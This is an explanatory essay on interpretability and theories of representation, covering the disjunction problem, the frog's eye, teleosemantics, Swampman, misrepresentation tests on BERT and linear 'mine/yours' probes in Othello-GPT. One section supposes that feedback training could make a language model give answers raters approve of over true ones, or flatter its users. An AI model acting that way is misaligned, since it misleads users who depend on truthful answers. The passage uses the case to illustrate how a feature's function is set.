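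None of the heads that Quirke tested in this way transferred an operation cleanly, though the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. These models may still have an internal state for addition that is spread over many heads or located elsewhere. The method could also be too weak to override an explicit instruction. In Qwen, a direction known to carry a task raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite.

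The Texas swap does better on this test because Claude's answer changed to the one expected from the labels. But the California features could either represent the state or just make "Sacramento" more likely. Repeating the swap with a prompt that asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas would distinguish these possibilities, because the answer should change to "Los Angeles" only if the features represent California.

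In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers to state the assumptions they use to infer a mechanism from an intervention's effect. For patching, these include the assumptions that the chosen parts account for all the relevant pathways, that the patch didn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the measured output reflects the property of interest. They also ask researchers to test at least one assumption and say how the conclusion would change if it failed. A high IIA or a large ablation effect can't replace this, since more than one circuit may pass the same test.

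Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers, a small sample chosen by hand. None had a section on such assumptions, and four didn't state any explicitly. A second check of 30 papers adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where you wouldn't expect to find such a section. But the request is reasonable however common the fault is. For the Texas swap, the assumptions would include that the stand-in's features match something Claude uses, that pushing the California features didn't activate a pathway that is normally inactive in Claude, and that the same features would represent California in a prompt that isn't about capitals.

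## Working out what would count as an error

Suppose a feature in an image classifier is active on pictures of dogs and on pictures of foxes at dusk. It might represent dogs, in which case its activation on the foxes is an error, or it might represent dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk, in which case there is no error. Both descriptions fit everything the feature does. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the second description joins two conditions with "or".

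How to explain or repair the classifier depends on what the feature represents. If it represents dogs, its response to foxes is a mistake, and the feature needs fixing. If it represents dogs or foxes, the feature is working properly, and the fault lies in later layers that treat it as a sign of a dog. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue written for interpretability researchers, adds that errors can look like extra meanings. A feature for horses that is sometimes active on cows at night may seem to have two unrelated meanings, when the network has misidentified a cow as a horse.

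### Why information leaves no room for error

Measuring information doesn't help identify errors, because the description that fits every case always scores highest. Suppose that out of 1,000 pictures, 100 show dogs, 10 show foxes at dusk and 890 show neither, and that the feature is active on all the dogs and foxes and nothing else. Its activity then carries 0.42 bits about whether a picture shows a dog, and 0.50 bits about whether it shows a dog or a fox at dusk. A researcher can always improve the fit by adding the exceptions to the label.

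Baker and colleagues describe someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes and then reaches left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that this person's visual system misrepresents where objects are. But its activity carries as much information about the objects' locations as anyone else's, so the amount of information can't be what makes it wrong. The philosopher Fred Dretske used a stricter notion, on which a state carries the information that a dog is present only if a dog is present. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that representation can't be the same as carrying information in this sense, because misrepresentation would then be impossible.

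Counting only what activates the feature in good conditions, such as daylight, doesn't settle what the feature represents. Dusk is a good condition for detecting dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk, so calling it a bad one already assumes that the feature is about dogs. Even in daylight there are too many candidates. Landau and Keren note that a brain's response to a dog correlates not only with the dog but also with the pattern of reflected light and the image on the retina that come between them.

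### What the frog's eye detects

Philosophers have argued about this problem mostly through the example of a frog catching flies. The experiments behind it come from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), in which Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve while using magnets to move small objects across the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the frog's eye. Earlier researchers had mostly used spots of light, but Lettvin and colleagues also wanted to try things a frog would eat or flee from.

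The researchers found four main groups of fibres, one of which responded to small, dark, curved objects. When a fibre in this group had a receptive field 7° across, a dark square 8° wide produced no response if it entered the field edge first and a good response if it entered corner first. Changing the lighting made no difference. In one test, the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, and the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

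Lettvin and colleagues' stated rule was to name each fibre after whatever quality excited it most, much as researchers now label a feature from the texts that activate it most. By that rule, the name for these fibres would be closer to "small dark moving thing" than to "bug perceivers", which Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call them. The frog is easy to fool. It will starve among motionless food, and it will leap at any object that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one.

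In the philosophers' simplified version, a single cell detects the object and triggers the snap. Its content might be a small dark moving thing, a fly, or frog food, and each of these gives a different list of errors:

| What moves past the frog | Small dark moving thing | Fly | Frog food |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A dark scrap of meat on a thread | Correct | Error | Correct |
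| A black disk moved by a magnet | Correct | Error | Error |

### Function as a standard

Many philosophers look to biology for a standard of error. A heart's function is to pump blood, and it keeps that function even when it stops beating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters of this approach usually define a thing's function as what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. If selection favoured the frog's cell for detecting food, then the cell fails at its function when it responds to a magnet's black disk, as a heart does when it stops. Misrepresentation is then a kind of failure to perform a function, and the standard doesn't depend on anyone outside the frog.

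Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander all take this approach, but they disagree about the frog. Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the cell's signal. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when the thing they caught was nutritious, so the content is frog food, and the frog is wrong about the disk. Neander looks at the mechanisms that produce the signal. The frog's eye can respond to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value, so the content is a small dark moving thing. On her view, a healthy frog that snaps at the disk has represented it correctly. Harding notes that people who take Neander's approach usually deny that an unhelpful environment can cause misrepresentation. They think something in the frog has to malfunction, as when a damaged cell responds though nothing is moving.

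Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and he used learning to explain how that function becomes definite. When an animal learns to recognise food by new sights, sounds and smells, its internal state has no fixed list of triggers. The triggers have only their connection to food in common, so the state's function is to indicate food. By this standard, it remains unclear what an inborn detector like the frog's has the function of indicating.

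Fodor objected in 1990 that natural selection can't favor one of these contents over another. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all small dark moving things were flies, and the flies were food, so a frog that detected flies would have caught the same meals and left as many offspring as one that detected small dark moving things. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this lack of determinate functions the main objection to such theories, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites attempts by more than a dozen philosophers to overcome it.

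Selection can sometimes separate properties that always occur together. Hearts thump whenever they pump, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so thumping isn't a heart's function. This reply doesn't settle the frog's case, because darkness and movement explain why the cell responds, and nutrition explains why responding was useful. Both belong to the same explanation. Millikan and Neander choose different parts of it, and evolutionary history doesn't show which choice is right, so Fodor seems to be right about the frog.

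### Functions that come from learning

Neural networks have no evolutionary history of this kind, but they are trained, and in Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, learning from feedback can also supply functions. A system has what Shea calls a task function when it robustly produces some outcome and selection or learning has stabilised that behavior. One of his examples is a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. An internal state then represents what it carries information about if that information helps explain how the system achieves the outcome.

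Training can supply a standard of this kind for the dog feature. Suppose the classifier outputs a probability $p$ that a picture shows a dog, based on how active the feature is. For each picture, the loss is

$$L = -\ln p \ \text{ if it shows a dog}, \qquad L = -\ln(1-p) \ \text{ if it does not}.$$

Suppose also that the training data contain nine dogs and one fox at dusk that look identical to the network, so it has to give all ten the same $p$. The average loss is lowest at $p$ = 0.9, and training stops there. The loss is then 0.11 for each dog and 2.30 for the fox. The response to the fox is therefore a mistake by the standard of the training loss, although the network could not correct it without doing worse on the dogs.

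Whether the response counts as an error depends on the training data. If the labellers had called foxes at dusk dogs, training would have rewarded the response, and there would be good reason to say that the feature's function covers those foxes too. If the data contained no foxes at dusk, training neither rewarded nor penalised responding to them, and the dispute between Millikan and Neander returns. A follower of Millikan could say that responding was useful in training only because the animals were dogs, so responding to a fox is an error. A follower of Neander could say that the feature is responding to the same shapes as always, so this is not an error.

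The dialogue on misrepresentation recommends looking at what training optimised a feature for, as well as what the feature does now. This is much easier for a network than for a frog, whose evolution nobody can rerun. Researchers can often search the training data for foxes at dusk, and they can retrain a small network on different data to see which cases shaped the feature. Part of Fodor's problem therefore becomes an empirical question for networks, but the problem remains where two properties always occurred together in training.

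### What training selects for in a language model

A language model's first and longest stage of training rewards it only for predicting the next token. If a flat-Earther's text goes on to say that the Earth is flat, a model that predicts those words is correct by that standard. One speaker in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* concludes that the model isn't misrepresenting anything "by its own lights". We call the sentence false because we care about the shape of the Earth, as we would if we read it in an encyclopedia.

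Some features in such a model could still be about something other than text. Predicting what a traveller's diary will say next may be easier for a model that keeps track of where the traveller is. If a feature lowered the loss because it tracked the traveller's location, Shea's theory allows its content to be that location. The feature would then be wrong if it indicated Paris while the traveller was in Rome, even if the next word were the same in both cases. But "the traveller is in Paris" and "the text will continue as texts about Paris do" may have been true in the same cases throughout training, which raises the same problem as the frog example, with the text in place of the small dark thing.

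Later training rewards a model for answers that people or automatic checks approve of. Suppose the approved answer is true on 950 of 1,000 questions, and on the other 50 the raters prefer a popular mistake. The model earns the reward on all 1,000 questions if a feature makes it give approved answers, but on only 950 if the feature makes it give true ones. If a feature survived because it produced approved answers, its function is to track approval, and it makes no error when it leads the model to give a popular mistake. A researcher who labels the feature "true" would be mislabelling it.

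A feature can also change its function. Penguins' ancestors used their forelimbs to fly, but selection now maintains flippers for swimming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories that account for such cases by basing function on recent selection. By the same reasoning, a feature that originally predicted how characters in novels flatter each other might acquire a new function if later training rewarded the model for flattering its users.

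It is less clear what counts as selection here. Harding points out that modern models are trained in several stages with different objectives, and that we often want to explain their performance on tasks nobody trained them for. It is also uncertain whether learning from examples in a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, can give a feature a function. Harding avoids these questions by letting the researcher specify the task. That makes the claim testable, but it means the researcher also sets the standard for error.

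### Swampman

If history determines content, two identical systems can differ in what they represent. In Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. The copy, Swampman, talks and acts like the original, but he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. According to Millikan's theory and others like it, Swampman's internal states have no content, so he isn't thinking about anything. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes critics who reject any theory with this consequence because they find it obvious that he is thinking.

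A similar case for networks would be a random number generator that happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained language model. Probes, ablations and patching would give the same results on both networks. Yet on a purely historical theory, only the trained network would represent anything. An ordinary copy of a model is different because it comes from the trained weights and inherits their history.

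As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but holds that he can acquire it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. A copy of a language model that arose by chance might never acquire content without further training, because its weights would stay fixed, unless learning within a prompt is enough.

Swampman is a good reason not to make history a condition for every kind of representation claim. If a trained model would help someone build a weapon, so would a twin whose identical weights arose by chance, and a safety researcher would want to describe the mechanism in both the same way. But real networks have histories, and we need some standard for calling a response a mistake. Training history can therefore be useful evidence about errors even if it isn't what makes something a representation.

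Geiger and colleagues suggest a standard that doesn't depend on history. Suppose a network gets 15 of the 16 possible inputs right on the earlier task of judging whether two pairs of shapes show the same relation. We could say that it compares the pairs and makes one mistake. We could also describe a more complicated algorithm with an exception for that input, which would fit the network perfectly. The network strictly implements the second algorithm by their definition of implementation, so under that description its answer to the exceptional input isn't an error.

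They see two possible reasons to prefer the first description. The simpler algorithm may predict the network's behavior better in new situations. The larger system may also treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. Either reason could justify saying that the network misrepresented the pair, even though the first description fits the existing data less well.

### What triggers a feature and what follows from it

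Neander and Millikan disagree because Neander looks at what causes the frog's signal, while Millikan looks at how the frog uses it. The same choice arises for features. Suppose a feature in a chat model is active whenever a message contains medical vocabulary, and later layers respond to it by making the model recommend a doctor. The feature represents medical vocabulary if we go by what triggers it, but if we go by its effects, it represents that the user is ill, since that is when recommending a doctor makes sense.

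Suppose the feature is tested on 100 messages. Forty contain medical words, of which 30 come from ill people and ten from healthy novelists who want help with a hospital scene. Another five come from ill people who write things like "my arm has gone funny", and the other 55 have nothing to do with medicine. The feature is active only on the 40 messages with medical words. It has made no errors if it represents medical vocabulary, but 15 if it represents that the user is ill, because it was active for the ten novelists and inactive for five of the ill people.

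These two readings require different repairs. If the feature represents medical vocabulary, the error is in the later layers, which treat medical words as a sign of illness. If it represents the user being ill, the error is in the earlier layers, which detect illness too crudely. Researchers who read the passages that activate the feature would probably label it "medical vocabulary", while those who steer with it would probably label it "the user is ill", so they should report which experiment the label came from.

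A reader commenting on the misrepresentation dialogue proposes a standard based entirely on later effects, under which a horse feature's response to a cow is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions. If the network confidently predicts a horse once the light is on, it was wrong. If it assigns equal probability to a horse and a cow, the feature may mean "horse or cow at night". This standard works for Swampman, and researchers can test it by reading the network's predictions.

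However, the commenter's standard can conflict with the one used in training. The classifier that gave nine dogs and one fox a 0.9 probability of being a dog was making the best possible prediction for pictures it couldn't tell apart. Its response to the fox looks sensible by the commenter's standard because the picture was ambiguous, but it counts as an error by the training standard because its loss was high. Both are reasonable uses of the word "error", so anyone who claims that a feature has misfired needs to specify which they mean.

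We also need to know what a feature is supposed to be about on a given occasion before we can call its activation an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of seeing crumpled paper blow down a street and taking it for a cat. The paper is the target, and the content is "cat". The target is often harder to identify in a language model. If a dog feature is active on "it looked like a dog, but it was a fox", the model may have misidentified the animal, or it may be correctly representing what the animal looked like. The text mentions a dog, so the activation isn't necessarily a false positive.

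### Running the misrepresentation test

BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and one of its activations may mark "waltzes" as a verb. To run Harding's misrepresentation test on this sentence, a researcher has to correct that activation and change nothing else.

The researcher can't simply read off how BERT's later layers interpret the activation. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins. The researcher trains several probes for parts of speech, keeping only accurate ones that resemble the way later layers might plausibly read the information. This usually means small linear probes. The corrected activation $h_{new}$ has to bring every probe $g$ closer to the true label:

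$$D_{KL}\big(p \,\|\, g(h_{new})\big) < D_{KL}\big(p \,\|\, g(h)\big).$$

Here $p$ is the true answer, which gives "noun" a probability of 1, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the probe's probabilities are from $p$. In this case, the distance equals $-\log_2$ of the probability the probe gives "noun". If a correction raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.9, the distance falls from 2.32 bits to 0.15.

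The researcher also trains probes for other properties, such as the sentence's grammatical structure, and checks that their outputs hardly change. Otherwise, BERT might improve because the edit repaired something else. Harding suggests finding a suitable edit by gradually adjusting the activation to reduce

$$L(h') = CE\big(p, g(h')\big) + \sum_Y \lambda_Y\, CE\big(g_Y(h), g_Y(h')\big),$$

where $h'$ is the activation during editing. $CE$ is cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. The first term rewards moving the part-of-speech probe towards "noun". The others penalise changes in the probes $g_Y$ for other properties, and each $\lambda_Y$ sets how much one of those properties matters. Nobody can test every property, so the researcher has to choose the ones that might offer a rival explanation.

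Finally, the researcher runs the later layers on the edited activation. If BERT now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, that supports the explanation. A random edit of the same size makes a useful comparison, as does applying the original edit to "She waltzes across the room", where "waltzes" really is a verb. If the probability rises for that sentence too, the edit may just make BERT more likely to label sentences "grammatical".

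Patching in an activation from another sentence is simpler, but Harding argues that it isn't quite the same test. It assumes that the activation in the source sentence is correct, when part of the aim is to find out when activations are correct. It also shows what would happen if BERT had represented this word as it represented a word elsewhere, while the explanation depends on what would happen if BERT had represented it correctly.

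The test can't solve the disjunction problem, because the researcher has to supply the true label. A researcher who tests the dog feature for "dog" will count its response to the fox as an error and try to correct it, while one who tests it for "dog or fox at dusk" will find nothing to correct. The task can help choose between these labels, since correcting the response to the fox should improve a classifier that has to name animals. But then the choice of task determines what counts as an error, and Harding acknowledges that her criteria offer little guidance on how to make content determinate.

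### Does representation require the possibility of error?

In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman objects to including misrepresentation among the criteria. Harding wants misrepresentation to help explain failures, but Yetman replies that success and failure also depend on how the system uses the representation. Someone who uses an accurate map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on highways will do fine with a map that is right only about highways.

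Harding could answer that the map's errors about side streets don't matter for the task of driving on highways, because the driver never uses that information. Yetman anticipates this reply and rejects it because it makes representation too dependent on the task. A map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets from any part of the city to any other, not just how they make one particular journey.

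A better answer is that the criterion only requires error to be possible. It doesn't require every error to cause a failure, or every failure to come from an error. Harding says that incorrect representations usually, but not always, make performance worse. Yetman's second map isn't a counterexample, because it is wrong about side streets and so can misrepresent them.

The examples are a problem for the test if we treat it as a definition, as in Harding's formal version, where an activation misrepresents a property if and only if correcting it improves the output. The highway driver's map is wrong about the side streets, but correcting them wouldn't help the driver. A driver who always turns the wrong way will get home with a mirror-image map but get lost if it is corrected. Networks could contain errors that cancel out in the same way. Improved output after a correction is therefore good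 evidence of misrepresentation, but an activation can be wrong even if correcting it doesn't improve the output.

Yetman also points out that knowledge can't be false, though we would still say it represents something. But the criterion applies to the vehicle. A brain state that amounts to knowing that it is raining could also occur on a dry day, when it would be a false belief.

Leaving out the criterion wouldn't solve the disjunction problem. Yetman's conditions require a state to carry information about something and to enable robust behavior related to it. If a classifier reliably outputs "dog" for dogs and for foxes at dusk, its internal state could meet those conditions for "dog" and for "dog or fox at dusk". We would still need the classifier's training history, its later predictions or a stated task to decide whether calling a fox "dog" was a mistake.

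## A full worked example: the board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. It makes a good worked example because the rules determine what is on every square after every move, so researchers can check a probe's output exactly and work out in advance which moves the network should predict after an edit to its activations.

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move passes.

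*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers, and its activations have 512 entries. It learns to predict the next square to be filled from only the list of squares filled so far. It receives no description of the rules, the board or the colours of the discs.

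The trained model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it (about a quarter of all possible games), and trained a new model on the rest. That model's error rate was still only 0.02%. But predicting legal moves doesn't by itself show that the model keeps track of the board. Tracking the board takes a fair amount of computation, because one move can change the colour of discs far away and a later move can change them back.

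### The first probes and edits

Li and colleagues first chose the content, whether each square was black, white or empty, and then looked for a vehicle by training a probe for each square. Linear probes had error rates of 20–23%, depending on the layer, not much better than the 27–29% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7% on the seventh layer, while on an untrained network their error rate was never below 25%. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

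They then tested whether the model uses this information. They picked a square and adjusted the activation step by step until the non-linear probe classified the square differently, such as black instead of white. They repeated this on every layer from the fourth onwards. They then compared the model's top $N$ predictions with the $N$ legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

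With the edits, the model averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases, compared with 2.68 without them. Each wrong move counts as two errors because it also takes the place of a legal one, so 0.12 means about one wrong move in 17 cases. The edits worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, averaging 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without them.

Like the swap of Texas for California in Claude, these edits are strong evidence that the model uses the feature, because they produced the particular moves the label predicts. They also show that the model can misrepresent the board, since the edited activations indicated a disc that wasn't there and the model's moves changed to match.

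### Mine, yours and empty

The linear probes failed for a simpler reason. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda describes neurons that were active on every other move. One of them seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when Black was about to move, and to the opposite colours when White was. In both cases, the opponent has D1 and the player about to move has E2.

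Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Their best probe was 99.6% accurate. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a new model of the same design and got nearly the same result. The linear results below come from their model, and the non-linear ones come from Li and colleagues' model.

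| Layer | Black, white or empty (linear) | Black, white or empty (non-linear) | Mine, yours or empty (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 95.2% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 97.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 95.4% | 99.5% |

### Why a linear probe finds one and not the other

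For an occupied square, let $c$ be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let $t$ be +1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. Then

$$m = c \times t$$

is +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Since $t \times t = 1$, we can also get the colour back from $m$:

$$c = m \times t.$$

Suppose a toy activation has just two entries, $(m, t)$. A linear probe's answer depends on whether $w_1 m + w_2 t + b$ is positive or negative. To read $m$, it only needs $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = b = 0$. To read $c$, it has to get four cases right:

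| Disc | Turn | Activation $(m, t)$ | The result must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | (1, 1) | $w_1 + w_2 + b > 0$ |
| Black | White | (−1, −1) | $-w_1 - w_2 + b > 0$ |
| White | Black | (−1, 1) | $-w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$ |
| White | White | (1, −1) | $w_1 - w_2 + b < 0$ |

Adding the first two conditions gives $b > 0$, and adding the last two gives $b < 0$, so no linear probe can satisfy all four. Training doesn't find a line that satisfies three of them either. If the four cases are equally common, the usual training loss is lowest when the probe gives black and white a 50% probability each in every case.

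A non-linear probe needs only two hidden units. If $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, then

$$c = \text{ReLU}(m+t) + \text{ReLU}(-m-t) - 1.$$

When $m$ and $t$ are equal, one of the units gives 2 and the result is +1. When they differ, both units give 0 and the result is −1. Nanda guessed that Li and colleagues' probes had learned something like this, which would mean the probes were doing part of the computation themselves.

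In positions where Black is about to move, $c = m$, and in positions where White is, $c = -m$. A linear probe for colour should therefore work if it is trained and tested on only one of these sets, and the probes for the two sets should point in opposite directions. Nanda trained both probes and found that each was nearly perfect on its own set and that they were nearly negatives of each other.

It remains to explain how linear probes for black and white reached 75%. After $n$ moves, $60 - n$ squares are empty, so over the first 59 moves an average of 30 of the 64 squares are empty, or 47%. A probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc would be right

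$$0.47 + 0.53 \times 0.5 = 0.735$$

of the time. Li and colleagues' linear probe got 73.3% on the first layer of an untrained network, almost exactly this. Empty squares are easy to recognise because, apart from the four in the centre, they are simply the ones missing from the list of moves. The few extra points on trained models may come from squares that are more often one colour than the other.

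*How High Is 0.6?* compares the probes with a baseline that uses facts such as who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but does not compute which discs were later flipped. This baseline was about 80% accurate with either set of labels. The linear probe for mine and yours scored 98.6%, which is good evidence that the model keeps track of flips. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, below the baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence of this.

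### Editing along the new directions

If the model uses "mine" and "yours", a much simpler edit should work. Nanda and colleagues steered the model along one probe direction at each layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,w.$$

Here $w$ is the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Changing a disc's owner this way led to 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and removing a disc led to 0.02, compared with 2.73. This simple edit worked as well as the step-by-step method, and it is more convincing because it is less likely to produce the right output in some unusual way.

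Hazineh and colleagues edited the board representation one layer at a time and found that changes to the last two layers didn't affect the predicted moves, although the probes there were among the most accurate. They suggest that the model has already used the board by then. They also trained a one-layer model, which chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read most of the board from it, but editing that representation didn't change its moves in the expected way. The evidence therefore shows that the larger model uses its board representation in the middle layers, but elsewhere it shows only that the information is present.

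Even the larger model may not always need the board. From about halfway through a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than a fully correct board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Yet edits to the board still worked then, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the model probably combines several methods.

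### Which label is right?

If we know whose turn it is, "black" and "mine" each follow from the other. The activation $h$ therefore carries the same amount of information about both:

$$I(c; h \mid t) = I(m; h \mid t).$$

The right label depends on which part of the activation we are labelling. Suppose the projection onto one square's direction always equals $m$, and that it is each player's turn equally often, whatever the disc's colour. Then the projection alone carries 1 bit about whether the disc is mine and 0 bits about whether it is black. Calling that direction "black" would be a mistake, since a high projection means a black disc on one move and a white disc on the next.

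A larger vehicle would combine the direction for $m$ with whatever the model uses to keep track of $t$. Together they determine both the colour and the owner of the disc, so there is a good case for saying that the model represents both, especially since Li and colleagues described their edits in terms of black and white, and the edits worked. Nanda and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the earlier ones.

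However, those edits can't show that the model uses colour separately from ownership. Each edit left the turn unchanged, so changing a disc from black to white also changed its owner. It was one edit with two names. The names do give different instructions for making it. If $w$ points from "yours" to "mine", an edit that makes a disc black is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,t\,w,$$

which means pushing towards "mine" on Black's turn and towards "yours" on White's. An edit that makes the disc mine is the same on every turn.

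A better test would change only the model's signal for $t$, in a layer where it has already computed who owns each disc. The predicted moves should stay the same if later layers rely on $m$, but switch to the other player's legal moves if they rely on $c$ and $t$.

We already have good reasons to expect the first result. Hazineh and colleagues point out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are mine and which are yours. If we swap the colour of every disc and whose turn it is, the legal moves don't change. Their paper and the one by Nanda and colleagues both report attention heads that attend only to one player's moves. Describing the neuron for D1 and E2 takes one simple condition in terms of mine and yours, but two in terms of black and white.

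So "mine or yours" is the better label for the individual directions and for what the model uses to choose moves. The activation as a whole also represents "black or white", but in the weaker sense that a small decoder can extract it.

Nanda and colleagues are cautious about treating one feature as more natural than another. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron that outputs the squared distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they suggest that the choice "may be in the eye of the beholder". Othello-GPT is an easier case because the projection for a square isn't enough to work out the disc's colour, whereas the gravity neuron's output is enough to work out both distance and squared distance.

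### One mistake or twenty

The two labels can also give different error counts. Othello-GPT's input doesn't mark passes, so after a pass the model has to infer that the same player is moving again. Suppose Black moves, White has to pass, and the model treats the next turn as White's. If there are 20 discs on the board, the activation will mark all the white ones as "mine" and all the black ones as "yours".

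Since it is really Black's turn, all 20 squares are wrong if the directions represent mine and yours. But if we work out the colours from the model's own turn signal, all 20 colours are right, and the only mistake is whose turn it is. The difference would matter when repairing the error. Correcting the turn might be enough in an early layer, before the model has computed who owns each disc, but in a later layer a researcher would probably have to change all 20 squares.

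This example is hypothetical, but the model does perform worse after a pass. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that it predicted a legal move in 99.94% of all positions but only 98.67% of those after a pass. We would need to examine the failures to know whether the model had the turn wrong.

The model's mistakes also become more common as the game goes on. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. Nanda and colleagues found that the board probes also become less accurate late in the game. The same errors about the board could cause both, or the model could be relying on its simpler rules by then. Harding's test could help distinguish these explanations. A researcher could correct the squares that the probe gets wrong and see whether illegal moves become less likely.

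### Looking for a second copy

Even if the directions for mine and yours are real and useful, the model might also store the board somewhere else. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the fifth layer that were 99.4% accurate. For each square, they then deleted the two directions its probe relied on and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were 33% accurate, the same as random guessing among three answers, and Singh and colleagues concluded that the representation is unique.

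The result is striking, since deleting part-of-speech information from BERT took 585 directions. But 33% is suspiciously low, because a probe that always answered "empty" would be correct about 47% of the time over a whole game. Perhaps the researchers weighted the three answers equally, or the new probes failed for some reason other than missing information. The test also can't rule out that a copy of the information remains in non-linear form or in another layer.

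There is also more than one way to describe the directions themselves. With 64 squares and three possible states, the linear probes use 192 directions, as if "mine on D1" and "mine on E2" had nothing in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_k$ for each state, and scores each combination by

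$$r_s^{\top} B\, f_k,$$

where $B$ is a matrix that the probe computes from the activation. The same vector for "mine" therefore has to work on every square. This probe reached 99% accuracy with only 58% as many parameters as the separate linear probes. A standard way of compressing the linear probes to the same size reached only 85%, so the directions share more structure than a general tendency to overlap.

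The vectors for squares also reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to adjacent squares, although the model had never received a picture of the board. Some of this pattern comes from the probe and the game, since a weaker version appeared when the researchers replaced the model's activations with random codes for each board. Edits based on the new probe led to almost no errors, even when the researchers changed several squares at once.

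Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model itself stores squares and states separately. Their probe and the 192 directions make nearly the same predictions, so we can't tell from the success of the edits which description is closer to how the model works.

### Models trained on other games

The findings about the board hold for more than one kind of network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, on Othello and found that all seven learned the layout of the board.

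The training games seem to matter more. Li and colleagues also trained a model on about 110,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. Their best non-linear probe had an error rate of 9.4% on this model, compared with 1.7% on the one trained on random games.

If a model relies on the board, two lists of moves that lead to the same position, with the same player to move, should give the same predictions. Cao and colleagues describe work by Vafa and colleagues in which the championship model failed this test, accepting a move after one opening but rejecting it after another that led to the same board. The model trained on random games did not have this problem. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) adds that the board representation is especially fragile when different boards allow the same next moves.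 This makes sense because a model that only has to predict the next move gains nothing directly from telling such boards apart.

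## How philosophers describe one act in many ways

Philosophers of action study what it is to do something, as opposed to having something happen to you. They have long disagreed about how to count acts. If a woman pulls a trigger and the shot kills a man, "she pulled the trigger" and "she killed him" are both true. Some philosophers say she performed one act, and others say two.

### The man at the pump

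In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has put a slow poison in the source, and nobody will notice its effects until it is too late for a cure. The people in the house are political leaders, and the poisoner hopes that better people will take power when they die. The man at the pump is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, refilling the house's supply and poisoning the people inside.

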